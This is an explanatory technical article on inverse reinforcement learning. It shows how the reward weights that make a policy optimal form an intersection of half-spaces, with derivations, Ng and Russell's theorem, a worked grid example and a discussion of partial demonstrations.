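# Which reward weights make a policy optimal: behavioral equivalence classes as intersections of half-spaces

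## Markov decision processes, linear rewards and expected feature counts

A behavioral equivalence class is the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In a sequential decision problem, an agent moves through a series of situations, collects a numerical reward in each, and tries to maximize the total. Usually a person specifies the reward function and a computer works out the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behavior that is assumed to be optimal. The behavior does not determine a unique reward function, because infinitely many fit it. For example, doubling every reward does not change which policies are optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

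Many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats this as the central difficulty of the problem and begins by characterizing the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) describes this set as an intersection of half-spaces and uses that description to decide which demonstrations would teach a learner the most. Deriving the half-spaces requires some standard definitions and the expected feature count.

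### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states S and a set of actions A. Its transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 35% of its value, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of growing without limit.

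A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may pick one action in each state or spread probability over several. Its value from state s is the expected discounted total of reward for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The Q-value answers a slightly different question. Suppose the agent takes some action a in state s, whether or not π recommends it, and goes back to following π from the next step on. The expected total is then

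Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state, and every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy.

Here the agent receives a reward for each state it is in, including the starting state. All the actions available in a state therefore earn the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* instead define the reward on state-action pairs, as do Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which extends Brown and Niekum's framework to several environments. The choice changes the formulas very little. Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards on state-action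 pairs add no real difficulty, since the features can depend on the action as well.

### Rewards as weighted sums

A feature is a number that describes some aspect of a state. Let φ(s) be the list of k such numbers for state s, and let w be a list of k weights. The linear reward is

R(s) = w·φ(s),

which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products. Abbeel and Ng's example is highway driving. One feature might record whether the car has just hit another, a second whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights then say how much the driver cares about each. Their reason for wanting to infer the weights is that people who drive perfectly well could not write them down.

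The reward must be linear in the weights, but the features can be any nonlinear function of the state, as Brown and Niekum note. The reward can therefore include thresholds and interactions. For example, a penalty that grows with the square of a car's speed is linear in the weights if squared speed is one of the features.

In principle, a linear reward can represent any reward function exactly. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) observe in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that one of the features could be the reward itself, but writing down that feature requires already knowing the reward. A more useful construction gives every state its own indicator feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so that the weights are a table of rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the same construction for a two-player game, with one indicator for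 each pair of actions, and adds that a better choice of features can require far fewer features. Using fewer features helps a learner because each observation then carries information about a weight that many situations share.

Once the features are fixed, a linear model cannot exactly represent a reward outside their span, which *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) counts as a real limitation of the approach. If the only features of a grid cell are "white" and "grey", for instance, all white cells must earn the same reward, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng allow for such misfit by writing the true reward as w·φ(s) plus an error term. They show that the policy their learning algorithm finds falls short of the expert's by at most a constant multiple of the largest error. This guarantee is useful when the omissions are small, but offers little when the most important feature is missing.

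Restricting rewards to linear functions also has a practical justification. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) credits Ng and Russell with the view that linear rewards are necessary for computational feasibility and generally sufficient, with any nonlinearity placed in the features. Its own method searches for weights inside a region defined by half-spaces, which makes sense only when rewards are linear. The behavioral equivalence classes here also depend on linearity, because they are sets of weights and so leave out any reward that no weights can express.

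### Expected feature counts

Put the linear reward into the definition of value. Every term of the discounted sum contains the same w, which does not change from step to step and does not depend on chance, so it comes out of both the sum and the expectation:

V(s) = E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …]
= w · E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]
= w·μ(s).

The vector μ(s) holds the expected feature counts from state s under policy π, with one entry per feature. If a feature is an indicator, such as "this cell is grey", its entry is the expected number of visits to grey cells, with later visits discounted. Abbeel and Ng call these vectors feature expectations. Barreto and colleagues call them successor features because they generalize Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which describes a state by the future visits it leads to.

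Nobody has to add up infinite sums to find them. The count from a state is whatever the state itself contributes plus the discounted count from wherever the agent goes next:

μ(s) = φ(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) μ(s′).

(If the policy randomizes, one averages over its actions too.) For an agent that starts with action a and follows π afterwards,

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) μ(s′).

These are Bellman equations, the recursions that values satisfy, with a feature in place of the reward. Barreto and colleagues also observe this and conclude that any method for computing values will also compute the counts. We can also solve for the counts of all states at once. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the states' feature vectors, T_π the matrix of transition probabilities under π, and M the matrix whose rows are the unknown counts. The recursion becomes M = Φ + γT_π M, so M = (I − γT_π)⁻¹Φ, where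 I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.

Now take the equation for μ(s, a) and multiply both sides by w:

w·μ(s, a) = w·φ(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w·μ(s′)
= R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
= Q(s, a).

So Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a). The environment and the policy affect this value only through the counts μ, and what is desirable affects it only through the weights w. Barreto and colleagues give the examples of an animal that values water and food differently as it gets thirsty or hungry, and a factory whose production line stays the same while its prices change. In both cases only w changes, so the new value of an old policy is the dot product of the new w and the policy's existing counts.

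The separation is also useful in the inverse problem, where the weights must be inferred from a known policy. Each Q-value is a linear function of the weights, and anyone who knows the environment can calculate the coefficients, which are the policy's expected feature counts. Brown and Niekum stress that this takes little computation because it requires only one policy evaluation and no further search for optimal behavior.

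Two policies with equal expected feature counts from a state have the same value there under every w. Abbeel and Ng prove an approximate version for counts averaged over the starting state. They show that if the count vectors of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, their expected returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1. Because μ(s, a) depends on what the agent does after its first action, different policies can have different counts in the same environment.

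### Half-spaces and cones

With two features, a weight vector w = (w₀, w₁) is a point in the plane. If n is an arrow at right angles to a line through the origin, the product n·w is positive for points on the arrow's side of the line, zero on the line, and negative on the other side. The half-space n·w ≥ 0 is therefore the line and everything on the arrow's side, and n is its normal. The algebra is the same with more features, but the dividing line becomes a plane through the origin for three features and a flat surface of one dimension less than the space for more than three.

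The half-space with normal (1, 1) contains the points with w₀ + w₁ ≥ 0, and the half-space with normal (1, −1) contains those with w₀ ≥ w₁. Their intersection is an infinite wedge with its tip at the origin, opening to the right between the two diagonals. It contains (2, 1) and every positive multiple of that point, such as (4, 2).

The wedge of reward weights that satisfy all the inequalities is a convex cone. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* defines a convex cone as a set that contains αw + βv for every w and v in the set and every α, β ≥ 0. Any intersection of half-spaces through the origin meets this definition. Each half-space is given by an inequality n·w ≥ 0, and if w and v both satisfy it, then n·(αw + βv) = α(n·w) + β(n·v) ≥ 0, so αw + βv satisfies it too.

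### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows of three cells. Cells 0, 1 and 2 form the top row, from left to right, and cells 3, 4 and 5 lie directly beneath them. Cell 1 is grey and the other five are white. The two features indicate a cell's color, with φ = (1, 0) for white and φ = (0, 1) for grey. A white cell therefore has reward w₀ and the grey cell has reward w₁, where the subscripts number the features, not the cells.

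The agent can move up, down, left or right, and its moves are deterministic. A move that would take it off the grid leaves it where it is but still uses a step. The discount factor is 0.9. Cell 0 is terminal, so the agent collects that cell's reward once, on arrival, and the process ends.

That last convention does more work than it seems to. If the agent instead stayed in cell 0 forever and went on collecting w₀ at every step, the white count there would be 10. The count in cell 3 would be 1 + 0.9 × 10, which is 10 again, and so on around the grid. Every all-white route would have the same count whatever its length, and the agent's hurry or reluctance to finish would reveal nothing about w₀. (In the matrix formula, counting cell 0 once means giving it a row of zeros in T_π.)

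The policy sends the agent left from cell 1, straight into the terminal cell. From cell 2, in the top right corner, the shortest way home is also to the left, through the grey cell, but the policy goes around it: down to 5, left to 4, left to 3, and up to 0. The counts follow by working backwards from the end:

- Cell 0 contributes itself and nothing more, so μ(0) = (1, 0).
- Cell 3 leads to cell 0: (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0).
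- Cell 4 leads to cell 3: (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1.9, 0) = (2.71, 0).
- Cell 5 leads to cell 4: (1, 0) + 0.9 × (2.71, 0) = (3.439, 0).
- Cell 2 leads to cell 5: (1, 0) + 0.9 × (3.439, 0) = (4.0951, 0).
- Cell 1 is grey and leads to cell 0: (0, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 1).

| Cell | Color | Move under the policy | Route | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | none (terminal) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
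| 1 | grey | left | 1, 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | white | down | 2, 5, 4, 3, 0 | 4.0951 | 0 |
| 3 | white | up | 3, 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | white | left | 4, 3, 0 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 5 | white | left | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3.439 | 0 |

We can use the same table to compute the feature counts for an agent that takes a different first action and then follows the policy. If the agent steps left from cell 2, it lands in cell 1, so μ(2, left) = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.9, 1) = (1.81, 0.9). If it tries to move up, it hits the upper edge, stays in cell 2 and takes the detour one step late, so μ(2, up) = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (4.0951, 0) = (4.68559, 0).

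The dot product of these feature counts with the reward weights gives the Q-values. Suppose the reward is −1 in a white cell and −4 in the grey cell, so w = (−1, −4). From cell 2, going down has a Q-value of −4.0951, bumping into the edge −4.68559, and cutting through the grey cell −1.81 − 3.6 = −5.41, so the detour is best. If the grey cell's reward is also −1, the detour still has a Q-value of −4.0951, but the shortcut improves to −1.81 − 0.9 = −2.71 and becomes the better choice. An optimal agent that takes the detour must therefore have weights that satisfy the linear inequality w · (4.0951, 0) ≥ w · (1.81, 0.9).

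## How one optimal choice becomes a linear inequality on the weights

Moving both terms to the left turns that comparison into w · (2.2851, −0.9) ≥ 0, which is a half-space constraint on the weights. Every choice an optimal agent makes yields a constraint of this form. Suppose that a policy π is optimal under the weights w, and that in state s it picks action a when it could have picked b. Then

Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b)
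w·μ(s, a) ≥ w·μ(s, b)
w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The first line holds because otherwise the agent could do better from s by taking b once and following π from then on. The second line writes each Q-value as a dot product, and the third collects the terms. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, derive the same inequality from the learner's side. A learner who sees a teacher choose a in s can conclude that a is at least as good as any other action there, which constrains the weights even though the learner never sees a reward.

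### What the normal vector means

Each entry of the normal n = μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) is how much more of one feature (negative if less) the agent expects to collect by choosing a instead of b and following the policy afterwards. In cell 2, going down instead of left brings 2.2851 more discounted visits to white cells and 0.9 fewer to the grey one. The agent chose down, so under its weights this difference cannot lower its expected return. If each white visit has a reward of −1, the extra white visits lower the return by 2.2851, and avoiding 0.9 grey visits makes up for that only if the reward for a grey visit is at most −2.2851/0.9 = −2.539.

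The features of s itself appear in both counts and cancel, which leaves

n = γ [Σ T(s′ | s, a) μ(s′) − Σ T(s′ | s, b) μ(s′)].

When the reward depends only on the state, the inequality depends only on where the two actions lead. If a and b lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, n is zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which excludes no weights. When the reward also depends on the action, as in the version that Larian and colleagues use, the immediate features no longer cancel. This adds the term φ(s, a) − φ(s, b) to n, but the inequality on w keeps the same form.

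The constraint is linear because the agent returns to π after trying b. Cakmak and Lopes, like Brown and Niekum, start the derivation with Q\*, the value of an action followed by the best possible behavior. Q\*(s, b) is the maximum of many linear functions of the weights w, one per policy. It is not linear in general, because the best policy after b can change as w changes. But if π is optimal, following π is also the best behavior after b, so Q\* equals Q and the derivation can use the fixed counts of π.

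The normal therefore depends on the whole policy, not just on the choice in s. Suppose the policy in the grid sent the agent down from cell 1 instead of left. Moving left from cell 2 would then lead home through cells 1, 4 and 3, which takes as many steps as the detour through 5, 4 and 3. The counts from cell 1 would be (0, 1) + 0.9 × (2.71, 0) = (2.439, 1), and the normal for going down instead of left in cell 2 would be 0.9 × (1, −1). That choice would imply only that grey is no better than white, whereas under the original policy it implies that grey is more than two and a half times as costly as white (if white has a cost at all).

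### Ng and Russell's theorem

One such inequality is a necessary condition for π to be optimal. Ng and Russell proved that all of them together are also sufficient. In matrix form, their theorem is that a policy π in a finite MDP is optimal if and only if

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is now a column vector with one reward per state, and T_a is the counterpart of T_π for an agent that takes action a in every state. The ≥ applies row by row, with one row per state.

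The last two factors of the product give the column of values, V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R, by the same algebra that gave the feature counts. *Policy Iteration* (Van Roy, 2025) uses this formula to evaluate a policy by solving one linear equation per state. Multiplying V by T_π gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and multiplying V by T_a gives the expected value of the next state if it takes action a. The condition is that the first is at least as large as the second in every state.

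The matrix inequality is the comparison of Q-values with the terms common to both sides removed. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalence by requiring the policy's action to have the largest Q-value, then dropping R(s), which does not depend on the action, and the factor γ in front of the sum. Dropping γ is valid only if γ is above 0. When γ = 0, only the current state's reward matters, so every policy is optimal, yet the matrix inequality would still exclude some rewards. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) restates the theorem with γ strictly between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem.

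For a linear reward, R = Φw. Since (I − γT_π)⁻¹Φ is the matrix M of expected feature counts, the theorem becomes

(T_π − T_a) M w ≥ 0 for every action a.

The row for state s is the expected next-state counts under π's action minus those under the alternative action, and it equals the normal n divided by γ. In the grid, for cell 2 and the action "left", T_π selects the counts of cell 5 and T_left selects those of cell 1, so the row is (3.439, 0) − (0.9, 1) = (2.539, −1). Multiplying by γ = 0.9 gives the normal found from the Q-values, (2.2851, −0.9).

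### The name of the set

For linear rewards, the behavioral equivalence class of π is

BEC(π) = {w : π is optimal from every state under R(s) = w·φ(s)},

and the theorem describes it as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each state and each rejected action.

Ng and Russell characterized this set without naming it, and Zhang and Parkes call it IRL^π. Zhang and Parkes wanted to find incentives that would lead an agent to behave as someone else wishes, as when a teacher gives gold stars for solved problems. The agent's own reward plus the incentives must lie in the desired policy's set. They connect the approach to revealed preference in microeconomics, where an economist infers what people want from what they choose. *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) applies the same inequalities to several agents who share one environment but have different rewards, such as visitors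 to a website.

Cakmak and Lopes then wrote the constraints in terms of feature counts, observed that they are half-spaces, and used them to choose the demonstrations that teach a learner the most. Brown and Niekum built on that work, credited the theorem to Ng and Russell, and called the set of rewards that make a policy optimal a behavioral equivalence class. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had already used "behavioral equivalence" in 2006, in work on planning among several agents, to group agents that behave alike rather than rewards.

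Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call the behavioral equivalence class the consistent reward set, and papers on the theory of inverse reinforcement learning often call it the feasible reward set. Some authors also define the class more loosely. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes the class of a demonstration as a set of possible robot policies, but its method converts each demonstration into a constraint on the reward weights, so it also works with a set of weights.

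Unlike the formula above, Brown and Niekum's includes an inequality for every optimal action in a state, because they assume that an agent with several optimal actions chooses among them with equal probability. If each state has a single optimal action, the two formulas are identical.

### Why checking single deviations is enough

Necessity is the more obvious direction of the theorem. If some action b has a higher Q-value in s than the policy's own action, then π is not optimal. This still needs proof, because the Q-value measures the return from taking b once and then following π, whereas a policy, as defined here, is a fixed rule that would have to take b on every visit to s. The policy improvement theorem covers the permanent switch. In the version in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), switching permanently to the actions with the highest Q-values never lowers the value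 of any state, and it strictly raises the value of each state where a single switch would have helped.

It is more surprising that the inequalities are sufficient, since they compare π only with agents that deviate once and then go back to it. When they hold, the last deviation in any series can be undone without loss, so a first deviation that lowers the return by itself cannot raise it in combination with a second.

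With weights (−1, −4), an agent in cell 5 that deviates from the policy π twice, going up to cell 2 and then left through the grey cell, gets a total of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 × 4 − 0.729 = −5.869. If it goes up to cell 2 but follows π from there, the total rises to −1 − 0.9 × 4.0951 = −4.686. If it follows π from the start, the total rises to −3.439, the value of the policy. Each step compares π with a single deviation from it, and the inequalities cover exactly those comparisons.

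The general proof repeats this argument for as many deviations as necessary. Let V be the value of π, and suppose every inequality holds, so that for all s and a

R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ≤ V(s).

Let π′ be any other policy, and let V_n(s) be the value of following π′ for n steps from s and π after that. V₀ is V itself. If V_n is nowhere larger than V, then

V_{n+1}(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π′(s)) V_n(s′)
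≤ R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π′(s)) V(s′)
≤ V(s).

The first inequality replaces V_n with something at least as large, and the second holds by assumption. If π′ randomizes, the same argument works after averaging over its actions. So V_n is at most V for every n. V_n is the value of an agent that differs from one following π′ forever only after n steps, when rewards are multiplied by at most γⁿ, so V_n approaches the value of π′ as n grows. The value of π′ therefore cannot exceed V either, and π is optimal.

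Van Roy proves the policy improvement theorem with the same kind of chain, running upward instead of downward, and his result gives a shorter proof that π is optimal. He shows that π is optimal if some policy acts greedily on the values of π, meaning it always picks an action with the highest Q-value, and has values no better than those of π. The inequalities make π greedy on its own values, so π can serve as that policy, and the condition on values holds because the two policies are the same.

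Dufton and Larson note that π is the only optimal policy if every rejected action in every state is strictly worse than the action π chooses. They enforce the strict inequality by replacing the 0 on the right-hand side with a small positive margin ε.

### How many comparisons the theorem saves

For a policy to be optimal, its action in each state must be at least as good as each of the |A| − 1 alternatives, which gives |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities. The matrix form has |S| × |A| rows, but Dufton and Larson point out that the rows for the policy's own actions are zero. The grid has 6 × 4 = 24 rows. Four are zero because the agent makes no choice in the terminal cell, and five more are zero because they correspond to the policy's own actions in the other cells, which leaves 15.

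Without the theorem, one would have to compare the policy with every other policy. With four actions in each of five cells, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies. Van Roy notes that such an exhaustive search is possible in principle but prohibitive even for modest problems. A ten-by-ten grid with one terminal cell has 4⁹⁹ deterministic policies, about 4 × 10⁵⁹, but the theorem requires only 297 inequalities.

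*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts by comparing the demonstrator's policy with every possible policy. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure d, the discounted frequency of each state-action pair, so the total reward is r·d for a table of rewards r. The demonstrator's measure d_e is optimal if r·(d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every possible d. Linear programming duality reduces these infinitely many inequalities to finitely many conditions on the rewards and one auxiliary vector, which acts as a value function. Occupancy measures depend on where the agent starts. If the agent can never reach a state, its behavior there doesn't affect d or constrain the rewards. BEC(π) is stricter because it requires optimal choices in every state, including those the agent never reaches.

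It is also possible to construct consistent rewards directly instead of testing candidates against inequalities. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with such a description and adapts it to problems of fixed length. For rewards on state-action pairs in the discounted setting, the recipe is to choose any values V(s) at all, choose a penalty A(s, a) ≥ 0 for each rejected action, set the penalty to 0 for the policy's own actions, and compute

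R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a).

The rewards built this way are exactly those that make the policy optimal. The formula also shows why many rewards fit the same behavior. Someone who knew the Q-values of all actions could recover the reward by subtraction, and *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that completely specified preferences determine a unique reward for a given discount factor. A policy shows which action is best in each state, but not the values or the size of the penalties. With only k features, however, most choices of V and A give a table of rewards that no weights can express. The inequalities on w avoid this problem because they constrain the weights directly.

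### The grid's fifteen inequalities

Each row below gives the normal, scaled as in the matrix form. The normal is the policy's next-cell counts minus those of the rejected action. For example, from cell 4 the policy leads to cell 3, with counts (1.9, 0), and going up leads to cell 1, with counts (0.9, 1), so the normal is (1, −1).

| Cell | Policy's move | Rejected move | Cell it leads to | Normal |
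|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | up | 1 | (0.1, −1) |
| 1 | left | right | 2 | (−3.0951, 0) |
| 1 | left | down | 4 | (−1.71, 0) |
| 2 | down | left | 1 | (2.539, −1) |
| 2 | down | up | 2 | (−0.6561, 0) |
| 2 | down | right | 2 | (−0.6561, 0) |
| 3 | up | right | 4 | (−1.71, 0) |
| 3 | up | down | 3 | (−0.9, 0) |
| 3 | up | left | 3 | (−0.9, 0) |
| 4 | left | up | 1 | (1, −1) |
| 4 | left | right | 5 | (−1.539, 0) |
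| 4 | left | down | 4 | (−0.81, 0) |
| 5 | left | up | 2 | (−1.3851, 0) |
| 5 | left | down | 5 | (−0.729, 0) |
| 5 | left | right | 5 | (−0.729, 0) |

Only the direction of a normal matters, because multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not change which weights satisfy it. For example, −3.0951w₀ ≥ 0 and −0.6561w₀ ≥ 0 both simplify to w₀ ≤ 0. The fifteen normals have four distinct directions.

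Twelve of the normal vectors point along (−1, 0), so a white cell cannot have a positive reward. In seven of them the rejected move runs into an edge, and in the other five it leads to a longer route to the terminal cell through white cells. Either way, the agent could have spent more time in white cells and did not. As Brown and Niekum explain, an agent with positive weights would delay reaching the terminal cell to keep collecting reward.

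The direction (0.1, −1) comes from the agent's choice in cell 1. By bumping into the upper edge, the agent could have stayed in the grey cell for one more step. This would have added a grey visit worth 0.9w₁ and delayed the final white visit, reducing its value from 0.9w₀ to 0.81w₀. Since leaving at once was optimal, 0.09w₀ ≥ 0.9w₁, or w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀.

From cell 4, the paths home through white cell 3 and grey cell 1 are equally short. The agent takes the white one. For that choice to be optimal, white must be at least as good as grey, which gives the vector (1, −1), or w₀ ≥ w₁.

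The last direction, (2.539, −1), means that from cell 2 the detour is at least as good as crossing the grey cell. Written out route by route, the comparison is

w₀ + 0.9w₀ + 0.9²w₀ + 0.9³w₀ + 0.9⁴w₀ ≥ w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.9²w₀.

The first and third terms on each side cancel because both routes start in cell 2 and both are in a white cell two steps later (cell 4 on the detour, the terminal cell on the shortcut). Dividing the rest by 0.9 leaves (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The 1 is for the white cell that the agent visits instead of the grey one, and the other two terms are for the steps that remain on the detour after the shortcut would have reached the terminal cell.

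The weights (−1, −4) satisfy all fifteen inequalities, though checking two of the four directions would have been enough to show this. The weights (−1, −1) satisfy fourteen and fail only the comparison between the detour and the shortcut, where 2.539 × (−1) + 1 = −1.539. An observer who never saw the agent leave cell 2 would therefore have no grounds to reject (−1, −1).

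## What incomplete or mistaken demonstrations imply

An observer usually sees some of an agent's choices, not its whole policy. Suppose that an agent that is optimal for its own weights, the teacher, starts in cell 5 and walks home through cells 4 and 3 while a learner watches. The learner sees three choices: left in cell 5, left in cell 4 and up in cell 3. Nine of the grid's fifteen inequalities belong to those cells, and they reduce to two:

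−w₀ ≥ 0 and w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

The constraint 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ is missing because it comes from cell 2.

In general, a demonstration D is a list of state-action pairs that the teacher has shown. Brown and Niekum define the BEC of a demonstration from policy π as

BEC(D | π) = {w : w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every (s, a) in D and every action b}.

These are the inequalities of the full class that come from the demonstrated choices. All weights in BEC(π) satisfy them, so BEC(D | π) contains BEC(π). Each further demonstrated choice either shrinks BEC(D | π) or leaves it unchanged. Larian and colleagues point out that the two sets are equal once the teacher has visited every state. They often become equal much sooner.

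The region from the cell 5 demonstration is a 45° wedge made of two cones. In the first, which contains the weights (−1, −4), w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, and the teacher's policy, with its detour from cell 2, is optimal. In the second, which contains (−1, −2), 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀, and the optimal policy is the same except that it goes left from cell 2, through the grey cell. The first cone spans about 21.5° and the second 23.5°, so a learner that picked a direction from the wedge at random would send the agent through the grey cell slightly more than half the time.

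If the teacher starts in cell 2 instead, it walks the same route with one more choice at the front, and that choice supplies the missing constraint. The BEC of this demonstration is all of BEC(π), even though the learner never sees the agent in cell 1. (The constraint from cell 1, w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀, follows from the other two.)

### What the learner would have to know

Calculating the counts μ(s, b) in the definition requires assuming a return to π after the rejected action b, but the teacher did not take b, so the learner may never have seen what π does next. A teacher planning a lesson can calculate these counts because it knows its own policy. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object that constraints of this kind require the learner to know the teacher's policy, or at least be able to sample from it, which is often unrealistic.

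A two-step problem shows what goes wrong. In state x, action a earns one unit of feature 1 and ends the process, while action b earns nothing and leads to state y. In y, action c₁ earns one unit of feature 2 and action c₂ earns one unit of feature 3, and both end the process. The discount factor is 0.9, and the weights are (w₁, w₂, w₃).

Say the teacher chooses a in x and would have chosen c₁ in y. The formula gives w₁ ≥ 0.9w₂. The weights (1, 0, 5) satisfy this, yet under them an agent could take b and then c₂ for a discounted reward of 4.5, so no optimal agent would have chosen a. A learner that knows nothing about the teacher's behavior in y has to compare a with the best continuation:

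w₁ ≥ 0.9·max(w₂, w₃).

This amounts to two half-space constraints, w₁ ≥ 0.9w₂ and w₁ ≥ 0.9w₃. A learner that did know the teacher would choose c₁ could also conclude that w₂ ≥ w₃. The formula uses the choice in y to calculate the feature counts but omits the inequality which that choice implies, so it doesn't describe what either learner would conclude.

Now let the teacher choose b, and let the learner see nothing further. With c₁ as the continuation the formula gives 0.9w₂ ≥ w₁, but the exact condition is

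0.9·max(w₂, w₃) ≥ w₁.

Both (1, 2, −9) and (1, −9, 2) satisfy it, since in each case b leads to a discounted reward of 1.8, which beats 1. Their midpoint, (1, −3.5, −3.5), does not, because there b leads to −3.15. An intersection of half-spaces contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so no list of linear inequalities can describe the set of weights that satisfy it. The set is a union of two half-spaces, one for each action the teacher might take in y. A learner that averages the rewards consistent with what it saw can therefore get a reward that is inconsistent with it. A learner that guesses c₁ when the teacher's weights are (1, −9, 2) will rule out the true weights.

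In general, the exact set for a demonstration is the union of the behavioral equivalence classes of all the deterministic policies that agree with it. Sixteen policies in the grid agree with the walk from cell 5, because the walk doesn't constrain cells 1 and 2, which have four actions each. The two cones are the equivalence classes of two of these policies, and the other fourteen are optimal only on the edge of the wedge. The union is convex and matches the half-space formula in this example, but neither is guaranteed in general.

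Lopes and Melo avoid the premise by making the values of states the unknowns instead of the rewards. If the teacher chose a in s, then

Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b)] V(s′) ≥ ε

for each other action b, with a small positive margin ε. This is linear in V, and the learner needs only the transition function to write it down. It picks the largest values that satisfy these constraints and an upper bound, and then calculates the reward as R(s) = V(s) − γ maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). That last equation makes V the optimal value function for R, so the continuation is always the best one under the learner's own reward. The price is that the method returns one reward instead of a set, and nothing forces that reward to be a weighted sum of the given features. The maximum has not gone away, either. It sits in the step from values to rewards, so a convex set of values can still turn into a non-convex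 set of rewards.

### The halfspace assumption

Brown and Niekum's paper predates the objection but partly answers it. Their proofs cover learners that meet what they call the halfspace assumption, which requires a learner that receives a pair (s, a) to enforce Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, b) for every action b. They show that three established methods do this when demonstrations contain no errors. These are Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward; maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the best-fitting reward; and policy matching.

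Such a learner does not need access to the teacher's policy, because Q\* is the optimal Q-value under the candidate reward, and the learner can work out how an agent with that reward would continue. The answer succeeds to that extent. But the condition is the exact one, with a maximum on both sides, and despite its name, it may not give the half-spaces of BEC(D | π) when the demonstration is partial.

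Suppose the learner in the grid example sees only one move, down from cell 2. The formula already gives the full class from this move, 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ and w₀ ≤ 0. That class excludes the weights (1, −1), even though the move is optimal under them. An optimal agent with those weights stays on white cells forever, collecting a total of 10 from any white cell except the terminal one. Moving down from cell 2 takes it to another such cell, which is as good as bumping into the edge. A learner that meets the halfspace assumption therefore has to keep (1, −1), although an agent with those weights never goes home. The formula rules them out only because μ(5) describes an agent that heads home from cell 5, which the learner hasn't seen.

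Brown and Niekum treat the two conditions as interchangeable in the guarantee for their method of choosing a small set of demonstrations, so the guarantee does not cover demonstrations that end early. This had little effect in their experiments, where they built demonstrations from single state-action pairs on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. With an average of about 17 pairs, the learner's policy chose a wrong action in 0.667% of states.

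### Complete trajectories

If the environment is deterministic, a teacher can remove the difficulty by carrying on to the end. The learner then knows the total discounted features of the demonstrated path, Φ(ξ), whatever the teacher would have done elsewhere. The path is optimal under w if and only if

w·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0 for every other path ξ′ from the same start.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) models an observer of a self-driving car who makes exact inferences, discarding every objective under which some other trajectory would have scored higher. The objectives that remain again form an exact intersection of half-spaces.

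In the two-step problem, a learner that sees b followed by c₁ obtains 0.9w₂ ≥ w₁ and w₂ ≥ w₃. The second inequality excludes (1, −9, 2), and the set of weights that satisfy both is convex. When one known linear function must be at least as large as each of several others, each comparison defines a half-space, and the weights must lie in all of them. When the larger side is instead a maximum of several linear functions, the learner knows only that at least one of several inequalities holds.

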